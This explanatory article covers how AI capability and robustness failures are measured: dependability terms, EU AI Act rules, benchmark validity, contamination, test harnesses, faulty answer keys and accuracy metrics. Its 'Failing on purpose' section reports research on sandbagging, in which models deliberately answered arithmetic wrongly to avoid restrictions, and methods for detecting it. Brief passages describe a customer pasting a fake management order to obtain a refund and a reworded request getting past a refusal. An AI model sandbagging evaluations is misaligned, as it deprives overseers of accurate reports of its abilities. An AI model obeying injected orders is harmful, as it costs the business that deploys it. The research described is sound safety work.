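# How capability and robustness failures of AI systems are measured and assessed in research and regulation

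## What it means for an AI system to fail

An artificial intelligence (AI) system fails when it observably does not do what its developer or user intends. Some systems fail because they cannot do the task at all. Others can do it, but not reliably. Their results change with the lighting or the wording, when someone tries to trick the system, or for no visible reason. Researchers measure these failures with tests, and regulators are writing rules about what the tests must show. Both groups use many of the same terms, including "accuracy" and "robustness", but often mean different things by them.

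### Models, systems and tests

Two invented products serve as examples. A skin-cancer detector receives a photograph of a mole and recommends whether to refer the patient to a dermatologist. A customer-service agent chats with an online shop's customers and can issue refunds without asking a human.

Each is built around a model, a mathematical function with many internal values. Developers train the model by adjusting these values on examples until its outputs are mostly right. The detector's model turns a photograph into a score between 0 and 1. The agent's is a large language model, which produces text in response to text. The system is the whole product around the model. The detector's system includes the camera software, the screen and the cut-off score above which the program recommends a referral. The agent's includes the shop's written instructions, a connection to the order database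 and a tool that sends money. A system can fail even when its model is good. If the developer sets the detector's cut-off too high, the program will fail to recommend referrals for patients with cancer, however accurately the model scores their photographs.

A task is a job defined tightly enough for someone to score the result. Testers score it using a test set, which consists of examples with known right answers that developers kept out of training. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that many teams share in order to compare systems. Developers usually try many versions of a system and pick the one that does best on some held-back examples. Results on those examples then overstate how well that version performs, because it may have won partly by luck. Careful developers therefore hold back another batch and use it only at the end. Article 3 of the AI Act, the European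 Union's 2024 law on AI, likewise separates "validation data", used to tune a system, from "testing data", used to evaluate it independently before it goes on the market.

A metric is a rule that turns results into a number. The simplest is the error rate, which is the number of wrong outputs divided by the total number of outputs. Suppose the detector's test set holds 1,000 photographs, 50 of which show melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The detector misses 10 melanomas and refers 40 harmless moles, so it makes 50 errors and its error rate is 5 percent. Someone who cares only about missed cancers would use the same results but divide 10 by 50 and report 20 percent.

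Scoring the agent requires a more elaborate test. Testers might script 200 customers, let the agent chat with each, and then inspect the order database to see whether each customer received the correct refund, if any was due. If the agent handles 170 cases correctly, the error rate is 15 percent. In that figure, a €5 overpayment counts the same as a €4,000 refund for a television that was never returned.

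### From fault to failure

Computer engineers had a vocabulary for failure well before AI agents were sold commercially. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error.

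Suppose the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, and an employee forgets to update the agent's instructions. The outdated instructions are the fault, which stays dormant as long as customers write in within the first two weeks. When a customer asks on day 20, the agent applies the old rule and classes the return as eligible. This wrong intermediate result is the error, which nobody outside the system has noticed yet. The failure occurs when the shop pays the refund.

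Many errors never become failures. The payment software might check the date independently and block the transfer, which engineers call protective redundancy. Or the customer might close the chat before the system uses the wrong result. Whether an error counts as a failure also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If the detector recommends no referral for a melanoma, but the dermatologist looks anyway and catches the mistake, the detector has failed. For the clinic, the wrong recommendation is an internal error that did not become a failure.

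Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish failures that come with a warning from those that do not. If a detector reports "image too blurred", the nurse knows it has not delivered a recommendation, but if it returns "no referral" for the same blurred image, the nurse has no reason to look again.

The chain fits AI least well at its first step, the fault. When a detector misclassifies a rare melanoma, there is often no faulty line of code. The cause may be too few such photographs in the training data, a poorly chosen cut-off, or both, and developers may never determine which. The 2004 definition allows for this uncertainty by describing a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error. The word "error" causes more difficulty because in machine learning it means a wrong output, as in "error rate", which a dependability engineer would call a failure.

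### A standard to fail against

These terms all depend on some idea of correct service. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against a system's function, meaning what it is for, rather than its written specification, because specifications can contain mistakes. A specification might, for example, require the detector to flag at least 90 percent of melanomas in photographs from a dermatoscope, the magnifying instrument that dermatologists hold against the skin. A product can fully meet its specification and still be unacceptable to its users, who may discover this only from the consequences. The paper accepts that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable".

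Specifications can also be too strict. The paper's example is a planned replacement for American air traffic control computers. Its original limit on complete outages was three seconds per year, which the 1994 contract raised to five minutes.

Under the AI Act, a system's performance depends on whether it achieves its provider's stated aim. *Article 3* defines performance as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose". That purpose is the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions. The provider's instructions, advertising and technical documentation determine what that use is.

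A skin cancer detector whose instructions call for a dermatoscope may miss a melanoma when someone at home photographs a mole with a phone. The detector still meets its specification, and it has not failed at its intended purpose unless the provider's advertisements show people using phones. But it has failed badly at what the person wanted, which was to find out whether to see a doctor. The Act partly addresses this through the concept of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. The user's aim cannot always be the standard, though. An agent that refuses to refund a return made three months late is working correctly, even though the customer wants the money.

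### The EU AI Act in brief

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. It bans nine practices, including social scoring, and places its main requirements on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I, or because it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications. Most duties fall on the provider, the firm or body that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. These duties include ensuring an appropriate level of accuracy (Article 15). The technical detail belongs in European standards called harmonised standards. Once the EU's Official Journal has published these standards, providers who follow them are presumed to comply with the law.

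Most of those standards do not exist yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that one standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. Partly because the standards were late, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

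The detector could well count as high-risk under the AI Act. Annex I of the Act includes the EU's medical-device law, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Life Sciences and Healthcare*, and a device that needs an outside assessment under that law becomes high-risk under the Act. The Act's duties then apply in addition to device law, Eglovitch (2026) reported in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. A pending reform of device law may loosen this. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations and so has an interest in the matter, warns that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. The refund agent matches none of the high-risk uses in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview.

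### "Lack of capability or robustness" and its neighbours

The AI Risk Repository, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) database that sorts risks from dozens of published frameworks into 24 subdomains, classifies failures of this kind as "lack of capability or robustness" (subdomain 7.3). The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines the subdomain as covering systems that "fail to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions". Their errors and failures can have significant consequences, especially in critical applications or areas that require moral reasoning. Automatic labelling has assigned more entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, to this subdomain than to any other.

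This definition is loose. It explains failure in terms of failing, and only the word "effectively" covers the capability half of the title. A detector that performs badly in all lighting belongs in this category as much as one that performs badly only in poor light.

The borders are looser still because of how the classification was built. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) started from an existing scheme, changed its categories wherever a risk did not fit, and coded each risk as its source presented it. Some of the resulting subdomains name a property of a system, while others name a type of output or a pattern of harm, so a single event can belong to several.

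Suppose a shop's agent tells a customer that returns are free when they cost €8. Subdomain 3.1, false or misleading information, covers AI that inadvertently produces incorrect information and so leaves people with false beliefs. The customer's €8 loss falls under 3.1, and the agent's inability to look up a price reliably falls under 7.3. If the agent had instead sent a wrong refund without explanation, only 7.3 would apply.

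An overall error rate can hide unequal performance across groups (subdomain 1.3). For example, a detector might be tested on 900 melanomas on light skin and 100 on dark skin, and miss 45 and 30 of them respectively. Its overall miss rate is 7.5 percent, which a clinic might accept, but it misses 5 percent of the melanomas on light skin and 30 percent of those on dark skin. The 30 percent miss rate is a lack of capability on dark skin, while subdomain 1.3 concerns the gap between the two rates. A detector that missed 30 percent in both groups would have no gap, but it would be worse overall.

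Security vulnerabilities (subdomain 2.2) overlap with subdomain 7.3 when an attack goes through the model's ordinary input. For example, a customer might paste in a paragraph disguised as an order from the shop's management, and the agent might issue a refund. The customer has exploited a vulnerability, but the agent also lacks robustness, because a change of wording was enough to make it fail. If the attacker had broken into the server and issued the refund directly, the agent's robustness would not have been involved.

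In subdomain 7.2, dangerous capabilities, the risk comes from what the system can do. For example, the model inside the refund agent might also be able to write software for breaking into computers, although its developer has trained it to refuse such requests. If someone rewords the request and gets the software, the model's ability to write it falls under 7.2 and its failure to refuse falls under 7.3.

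Capability failures are hardest to distinguish from those in subdomain 7.1, AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones. Suppose developers trained the agent to maximise customers' satisfaction ratings, and it now refunds nearly everyone. The shop's accounts would look the same if the agent were unable to follow the returns policy. A tester could ask the agent which of 50 returns qualify. If it sorts them correctly but then refunds all 50 when customers ask, inability is not the explanation. Wrong answers are less conclusive, because they could come from a lack of ability or from an agent that had learned to give whatever answer leads to a refund.

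### Does policy assume that AI works?

Raji, Kumar, Horowitz and Selbst argued in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that scholars, journalists and policymakers tend to debate whether a system is ethical or in line with human values while assuming that it works. A hiring tool that cannot tell good applicants from bad ones is unacceptable even if it rejects every group at the same rate, because it harms applicants without benefiting the employer.

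"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" (Raji et al., 2022) uses case studies to sort AI failures into four classes. Impossible tasks are those no system could do, such as reading criminality from a face. Engineering failures come from bad design, bad implementation or missing safety features, as when a detector has the wrong cut-off. Post-deployment failures occur when a system in use meets changed conditions, attackers or interactions nobody planned for. Communication failures occur when sellers overstate or misdescribe what a product can do.

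The taxonomy covers more than the MIT definition because it includes communication failures, which can occur when the software has no defect but someone overstates what it can do. Testing may not reveal that a task is impossible. A program that guesses from faces who has a criminal record may score well because the photos in the test set share incidental features that the program learned to rely on. Consumer-protection and product-liability law already deal with products that do not work, so a regulator who starts by asking whether an AI system works can use those laws without first settling what ethical AI would be.

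In EU law, the assumption that AI systems work has weakened since 2022. The AI Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its purpose, and providers of high-risk systems will have to meet performance requirements, though the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. Medical-device law never made the assumption, since manufacturers have long had to supply clinical evidence. The assumption has lasted longer elsewhere. The Act's duties depend on what a system is for, so a shop can use a refund agent with a 15 percent error rate, and the high-risk rules don't require anyone to measure that rate.

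The Act prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces and education and treats it elsewhere as high-risk, which means a provider may sell it after meeting the requirements. The legislators recorded doubts about the science in the Act's preamble, but the European Commission's overview presents the prohibitions as protection against threats to people's safety, livelihoods and rights. To show why new rules were necessary, the overview gives the example of a person who cannot find out whether an AI decision on a job or a benefit was unfair. It does not discuss whether the system was any good at choosing employees, which is the kind of omission the 2022 paper criticized.

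The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues more broadly in *Consulting the Record* that AI's benefits are "overstated and underproven" in fields that include education, healthcare and government services. It chose those fields partly because organised groups there were already contesting the use of AI. That is a reasonable way to find systems that went into use unproven, but not to estimate how common they are.

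## Capability: when a failed test shows that a system cannot do something

When a shop's refund agent mishandles 30 of 200 test customers, the test shows that it failed in those cases, but not whether it is unable to handle such customers. The shop needs a better model if the agent lacks the ability, but may only need to repair a database connection if something in the setup blocked it.

### Capability as a disposition

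A capability is what philosophers call a disposition, like solubility. A sugar lump in a dry jar is soluble because it would dissolve if someone put it in water. Likewise, a system has a capability if it would succeed often enough when given the task and a fair chance. A skin-cancer detector may already be capable of recognising melanomas before anyone has switched it on, while another may lack that capability even though it got a single photograph right by luck.

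The philosophers Harding and Sharadin defend a definition of this kind in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). They argue that a model can do something exactly when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". A model need not want anything to "try" in this sense, and they spend much of the paper replacing the word with conditions that a tester could check.

Deciding whether a system succeeds "often enough" requires a numerical threshold. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training improves reasoning, sorts tasks by the probability that a model solves them with a fixed amount of computation. Below a tiny bound, ε, success is practically impossible. Above a chosen level, δ, the model solves the task reliably. In between, it succeeds now and then, sometimes by a lucky guess. The right δ depends on the use. A shop might want 0.99 for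 refunds, while a mathematician who can check proofs quickly might accept 0.02, because 100 independent attempts at that rate have an 87 percent chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A system can therefore be capable of a task, for some purposes, without solving it consistently.

A single failure is weak evidence that a system cannot do something. A model can miss a question because of a random slip, ambiguous wording or a scoring program that misread its answer. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) therefore treats such a failure as "an observation rather than a diagnosis" and defines capability as a stable pattern of results across groups of similar test items. Suppose that 18 of the agent's 30 failures came from 20 customers who had all used a discount code and wanted to return part of the order. The agent handled 2 of those 20 cases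 correctly (10 percent) and 168 of the other 180 (93 percent). From this pattern, the tester may reasonably suspect that the agent cannot work out refunds for partial returns of discounted orders.

"A fair chance" is harder to define. Linguists have long separated competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker says on a given day. Someone who muddles a sentence when tired still knows the grammar. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machines and argues that a strange failure may come from a superficial obstacle rather than a missing capacity. An image classifier that has to pick one of a thousand fixed labels cannot answer "coloured noise", as a person could, so its absurd label for a meaningless picture is weak evidence about what it can recognise.

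### Four assumptions behind "it cannot"

To get from "the agent failed these 18 customers" to "the agent cannot work out discounted refunds", the tester has to assume four things:

1. The test measures that capability and not some other one.
2. The elicitation was adequate. Elicitation is the testers' word for the prompts, tools, time and attempts they supply to bring out what a system can do.
3. The agent was not underperforming on purpose.
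4. The scoring was right.

If all four are true and there are too many failures to explain by chance, the agent lacks the capability by definition, because it usually failed in conditions where a capable system usually succeeds. But any of the four can be false. The discount customers might also have been the ones who wrote in Portuguese. The database tool might show list prices but not what the customer paid. The answer key might leave out the discount, in which case the agent was wrong only in the 2 cases marked as successes.

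### Does the test measure the capability?

A test has construct validity to the degree that its scores are evidence about what the tester wants to measure. A benchmark can give the same score every time and still miss much of what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly, and "reasoning" in a language model can't be observed directly either. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations go wrong, breaks validity into separate questions, such as whether the tasks cover the relevant domain, whether scores correlate with those on related tests, and whether scores predict behaviour in use.

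Many language-model benchmarks give users little reason to be confident that a failed test shows that a system cannot do something. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, published from 2018 to 2024, that each introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. A keyword search and a language model narrowed the initial 46,114 articles to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and selected the final 445.

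About 78 percent of the 445 articles defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about four benchmarks in ten measured something with a widely agreed definition. Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks. About 12 percent took all their questions from readily available data, and another 27 percent took some of them that way. Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53 percent gave evidence that the benchmark was valid.

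The reviewers give AIME, an American mathematics competition, as an example of convenient data. AIME forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A good score on a benchmark built from those questions therefore cannot predict how a model will do with awkward numbers, which are harder for language models. Benchmarks can also understate what a model can do. About a fifth of those reviewed required answers in a structured format such as JSON, a notation that programs can read, and a model that can solve the problem may still get the brackets wrong.

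These percentages are less precise than their decimal places suggest. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 articles, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies published without peer review, and it stops at 2024. A benchmark may also be valid even if its paper doesn't discuss validity.

A failed benchmark can show that a system lacks a capability if the tester limits the claim to what the test supports, even though hardly any benchmark has been shown to measure the capability it is named after. Bean and colleagues do this with GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They judge it generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, and object only when people use the results to make claims about "logical reasoning". The claim about the refund agent needs even less narrowing, because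 its test consists of the same task as its job, responding to customers who ask for refunds.

When a task requires several skills, testers can check them one at a time. They could give the agent only the arithmetic, with no customer or database, by asking for the refund on one of two €50 items bought with 20 percent off the order. If it answers €40 every time, it can do the arithmetic and the failure has another cause, perhaps in finding the order or reading the returns policy.

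### Test answers in the training data

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers appear in a model's training data, so that the model may recall an answer it could not have worked out. Because developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, this is likely to happen even when everyone acts in good faith. Bean and colleagues also describe a slower version, in which hundreds of teams keep whichever techniques raise the score on one popular benchmark, and the techniques end up fitted to it even though nobody trained on the answers.

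Testers look for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty. With GSM8K, scores dropped significantly on the new questions, and the reviewers conclude that contamination probably contributed to the rise in scores over the years. Testers can also guard against contamination by keeping the questions secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a series of puzzle benchmarks for AI, reports top scores only on tasks it has not made public.

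Contamination mostly casts doubt on successes. If a model has seen the answers and still fails, the failure is stronger evidence that it lacks the capability. But a leaked benchmark can make the failures of a model that hasn't seen it look worse than they are. Suppose one model memorised half the questions and scores 90 percent, while another has never seen them and scores 75 percent. A reader of the ranking will think the second model lacks something the first one has, but the order might reverse on fresh questions. Memorisation can also cause a failure directly, when a tester changes one detail of a famous puzzle and the model gives the original answer.

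### Did the system have a fair chance?

One setting can greatly change a test score, and the effect is easiest to see in a very small model. Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 7.9 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, in its "thinking" mode, which writes out long reasoning before answering. On 93 percent of the problems it repeated itself until it hit the limit on output length. OpenAI's much larger model GPT-6 Astra then edited 0.016 percent of the small model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and the score rose sixfold to 48.1 percent. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that the unedited model scores between 44 and 52 percent with thinking mode off, which is the default. Similar edits to a second small model, which rarely loops, raised its score from 6.8 percent to at most 7.7 percent. The first model could therefore already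 solve many of the problems, and its 7.9 percent score reflected its tendency to repeat itself.

The same issue arose on a larger scale in 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's benchmark of small two-dimensional games. The games come without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, rules and goal by acting. A system's score depends on both how far it gets and how few actions it needs compared with people, so a score of 70 percent does not mean it finished 70 percent of the games. When the benchmark came out in March, every leading model scored below 1 percent, according to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*.

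In July OpenAI objected to the way ARC Prize was running its models. Its researchers had been puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored 7.8 percent on puzzle games. Any test of an agent needs a harness, software that gives the model each new situation, carries out its actions and controls what it remembers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces the score to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from only its past moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record grew past 175,000 characters.

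OpenAI's harness kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 percent to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has a stake in the result, but its explanation is specific, and ARC Prize's later tests support it. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, ARC Prize replied at the time that it used one standard approach, without any provider's special settings, to keep comparisons fair.

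By September ARC Prize was testing with both a standard and an adapted setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for each level of "reasoning effort", a setting for how much a model reasons privately before it acts. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

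| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its memory intact, the model scored at least 96.7 percent at every level of reasoning effort. Without its memory, it scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent, and it did worse with a little private reasoning than with none. This may be because a model with no private reasoning has to do its thinking in the notes, which carry over to the next move, but ARC Prize does not test this. The adapted setup also cost less at every level of effort.

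### Which score is the capability?

GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, scored 100 percent on the adapted setup and 70.3 percent on the standard one, according to figures from ARC Prize that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The two scores measure different capabilities. The 100 percent shows that the model can work out unfamiliar games. The adapted setup gives it back only its own earlier thinking, with no added information about how a game works, so the solutions must have come from the model. The 70.3 percent shows how well it can work out the games when it also has to decide, move by move, what is worth writing down.

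The second ability is worth measuring too. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can as efficiently as a human, should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. Those conditions are also the same for every company, which makes them better for ranking models. But the 70.3 percent score does not mean that the model is unable to learn some of these games, because the 100 percent score shows that it can learn them all.

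Comparing scores across the two setups is misleading. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup in September, and GPT-6.2 scored 100 percent on the adapted one, which looks like a gain of 37 points in eleven weeks. When both models are compared on the same setup, the gain was 7.6 points on the standard setup and 0.1 points on the adapted one. ARC Prize's *Results* page makes the mistake easy because it lists only one figure for each model, which for GPT-6.2 is 100.00 percent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for announcing an era of general intelligence based on GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9 percent with the adapted harness. That criticism is reasonable, but the headline overstates it, because the harness contained no information about how to play the games either.

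Human scores need the same care. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve all of the games does not mean that every person can. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's own logs that the average human tester scored 48 percent. That would put GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 38.3 percent about ten points below the average tester, though it was about 62 points below a perfect score. For the earlier benchmark ARC-AGI-2, a task counted as "solvable by humans" if at least two of the two to ten people who tried it had solved it. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an inflated idea of human competence.

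A better harness can raise a score from 13 percent to 38, so a failed test cannot strictly prove that a model lacks a capability. An untried setup might still succeed. Testers can, however, state the conditions under which the model failed ("cannot do this with only its own notes, at any level of effort") and keep improving those conditions until the score stops changing. The help they provide must not do the task being tested. A calculator spoils a test of arithmetic but may be appropriate in a test of accounting. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run its own programs, the model built maze solvers and planners for individual games, and ARC Prize said that those results describe the model and its tools together.

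### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

A year earlier, researchers had argued over the same assumption with less evidence. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, on four kinds of puzzle with adjustable difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well on small puzzles, but past a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. As they approached that size, they wrote less working, although they were well below their output limit. Supplying the algorithm in the prompt did not help much. Many readers took the paper as proof that such models do not really reason.

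Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a short comment that began partly as a joke and contained mistakes, but made two serious points. The first was that the models could not output enough text to list every move for the larger towers. A tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 32,767 for fifteen disks. If each move takes ten tokens (fragments of words) to write down, that requires over 300,000 tokens, and the models had about 64,000. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, models wrote a correct one. The second point, which was more damaging to Apple, concerned the river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but Apple's researchers included such cases and marked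 the models wrong for not solving them.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a replication by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, found that the models could solve river crossings with more than 100 pairs when the puzzles had solutions, so the apparent inability came from the test. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models still started failing at around eight disks, even when the researchers let them answer in stages. Eight disks take 255 moves, or roughly 2,500 tokens at the same rate, which is far below any output limit. Output length therefore explains the failures on the largest towers but not those at around eight disks.

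The models of 2025 could not carry out a long procedure without a slip, but they may still have known the procedure perfectly well. If a system gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time and its slips are independent, it will solve a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle only about 36 percent of the time. Most people would do worse, and few would conclude from this that people cannot reason.

### Failing on purpose

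Sandbagging means deliberately scoring below one's ability. An image classifier such as the skin-cancer detector cannot sandbag, because nothing in a photograph reveals that a test is under way, but a language model can read about its own test. Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, studied this in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024). Models taking an arithmetic test came across a document which said that a high score would lead their developers to restrict what they could do. Several models got more sums wrong than they did when a high score carried no such penalty.

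The experimenters supplied the motive in a document that ordinary tests do not contain, so sandbagging is not a safe assumption behind every bad score. The possibility is harder to dismiss when test results decide what a developer may release, because a model may know about such rules from its training data. Concern about sandbagging has also continued since the models of 2024. Mowshowitz lists it among the things that users of GPT-6.2 Astra have to watch for.

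Some sandbagging can be detected from the score alone. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that guesses at random will get about 25 right. A score of 10 is about three and a half standard deviations below that, and the most likely explanation is that the model can identify many of the correct answers and avoids them. Sandbagging can't be detected this way if the model aims for 25 or imitates a weaker model throughout.

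Training a model on a task is a stronger check of whether it lacks the ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues taught models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Training the locked models on a few good examples of the task was often enough to restore the full ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team build models that underperformed on cue and another team try to identify them. The second team could not do so reliably, but a little training, sometimes on a single correct demonstration, restored the hidden performance.

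When training raises a model's score, it may have revealed an ability or created one. Testers can usually tell which from the amount of training. One worked example is too little to teach chemistry, so if it raises a model's score on a chemistry test from 20 percent to 90, the model already had the ability. If the model had trained on ten thousand examples, the tester could no longer tell. The method also needs someone who can supply correct demonstrations, which limits its use on tasks that are too hard for the testers.

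### Wrong answer keys

Answer keys often contain errors, so a system can fail a test despite behaving correctly. Tau-bench, a benchmark from 2024, tests customer-service agents. The agent chats with a simulated customer, follows a written policy and changes records in a database, and a program compares the final state of the database with the correct one. In the airline part, 24 of the 50 tasks contained errors. If every one of those errors caused the program to reject correct behaviour, a flawless agent would score 52 percent, and a reader would wrongly conclude that it fails at nearly half the tasks.

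Scoring errors can also make an agent look more capable than it is. In some tau-bench tasks the correct outcome is to change nothing, for example because the policy forbids the refund. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) pointed out that an agent that does nothing passes these tasks, and that it passed 38 percent of the airline set. A benchmark with scoring errors may therefore give a capable agent a low score, or give a middling score to an agent that does nothing.

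Simple question-and-answer tests can also fail a model that gave the right answer. Bean and colleagues found that 81 percent of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, in which a program checks whether the answer is identical to the one in the key. Such a program marks "€40.00" wrong if the key has "40". These scoring errors are easy to find by reading a few dozen of the failed answers.

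In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues ran a range of models on fifteen well-known benchmarks and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected or removed questions with wrong or ambiguous answers and called the resulting sets "platinum" benchmarks. Developers had come to attribute the last few percent of errors on several of the original benchmarks to noise in the answer key. This was true of some of those errors, but leading models of the time also failed some elementary word problems with indisputable answers.

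The second finding is more useful than the first because it shows how models fail when a faulty question or answer key can't explain the failure. The method misses a faulty answer key if every model gives the same wrong answer as the key, since no model appears to have erred and nobody reviews the question. Cleaning therefore removes undeserved failures more thoroughly than undeserved passes, so platinum scores may still be slightly too high.

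### Capability in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses the word "capabilities" without defining it. Article 13 will require providers of high-risk systems to describe the system's "capabilities and limitations of performance" in the instructions for use, with performance again judged against the intended purpose. This duty covers what the delivered product does under the conditions for which its provider sells it, whereas researchers study what a model could do under good conditions.

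A model's capability can differ from the performance of the product that uses it. Suppose the detector's model catches 95 percent of melanomas in full-size photographs, but the app compresses each picture to save data, and the model catches only 80 percent in compressed pictures. A researcher would say that the model can recognise 95 percent of melanomas and that the app's compression lowers its performance. For the clinic and under the Act, the relevant figure is 80 percent, so the provider cannot defend the product by citing the higher one.

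The higher number matters most when the capability is dangerous, such as writing software to break into computers, because an attacker may work to find the setup that the testers missed.

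## Accuracy: which errors count and how many are too many

Even when a test is fair, summarizing its results with an unsuitable measure can make a useless program look excellent. Suppose a health service asks 100,000 people to photograph a mole, and 200 of them have melanoma. A program that always answers "no melanoma" is right about 99,800 people, so it is 99.8 percent accurate. A detector that finds 180 of the 200 melanomas, but also refers 4,990 people who don't have one, is only 95.0 percent accurate.

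### Counting two kinds of error

A confusion matrix sorts a system's outputs by the answer given and the correct answer. For the detector, a "positive" is any recommendation to see a dermatologist, right or wrong.

| | Detector refers | Detector does not refer |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma (200 people) | 180 true positives | 20 false negatives |
| No melanoma (99,800 people) | 4,990 false positives | 94,810 true negatives |

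Most of the common metrics for yes-or-no systems come from these four counts.

| Metric | What it measures | Detector | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical accuracy | Share of all answers that are right | 95.0% | 99.8% |
| Recall, or sensitivity | Share of melanomas that the program refers | 90% | 0% |
| Specificity | Share of people without melanoma whom it does not refer | 95% | 100% |
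| Precision, or positive predictive value | Share of referrals that are melanomas | 3.5% | none, as it refers nobody |
| Negative predictive value | Share of "no" answers that are right | 99.98% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of recall and specificity | 92.5% | 50% |

Statistical accuracy ranks the wrong program first because 998 of every 1,000 people have no melanoma, so the score mostly reflects how often a program clears those people. Recall, the share of melanomas a program finds, is zero for the program that always answers "no". But recall alone is just as misleading, since a program that refers everybody gets a perfect score.

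The detector's precision is very low, largely because melanoma is rare. It refers about 28 people without melanoma for each melanoma it finds. Even with a specificity of 99 percent, it would raise 998 false alarms, and its precision would be only about 15 percent.

The F-score combines precision (P) and recall (R) in one number. Its usual form, F1 = 2PR / (P + R), stays close to the lower of the two, so the detector scores 0.067 out of 1 despite its high recall. A more general form is (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R), and testers who care more about recall than precision set β above 1.

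All these figures depend on the detector's cut-off score, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless mole. Suppose two melanomas score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless moles score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The melanoma scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC helps developers compare models, but a clinic has to run the detector at one cut-off and cannot tell from the AUROC how many melanomas the detector will miss there.

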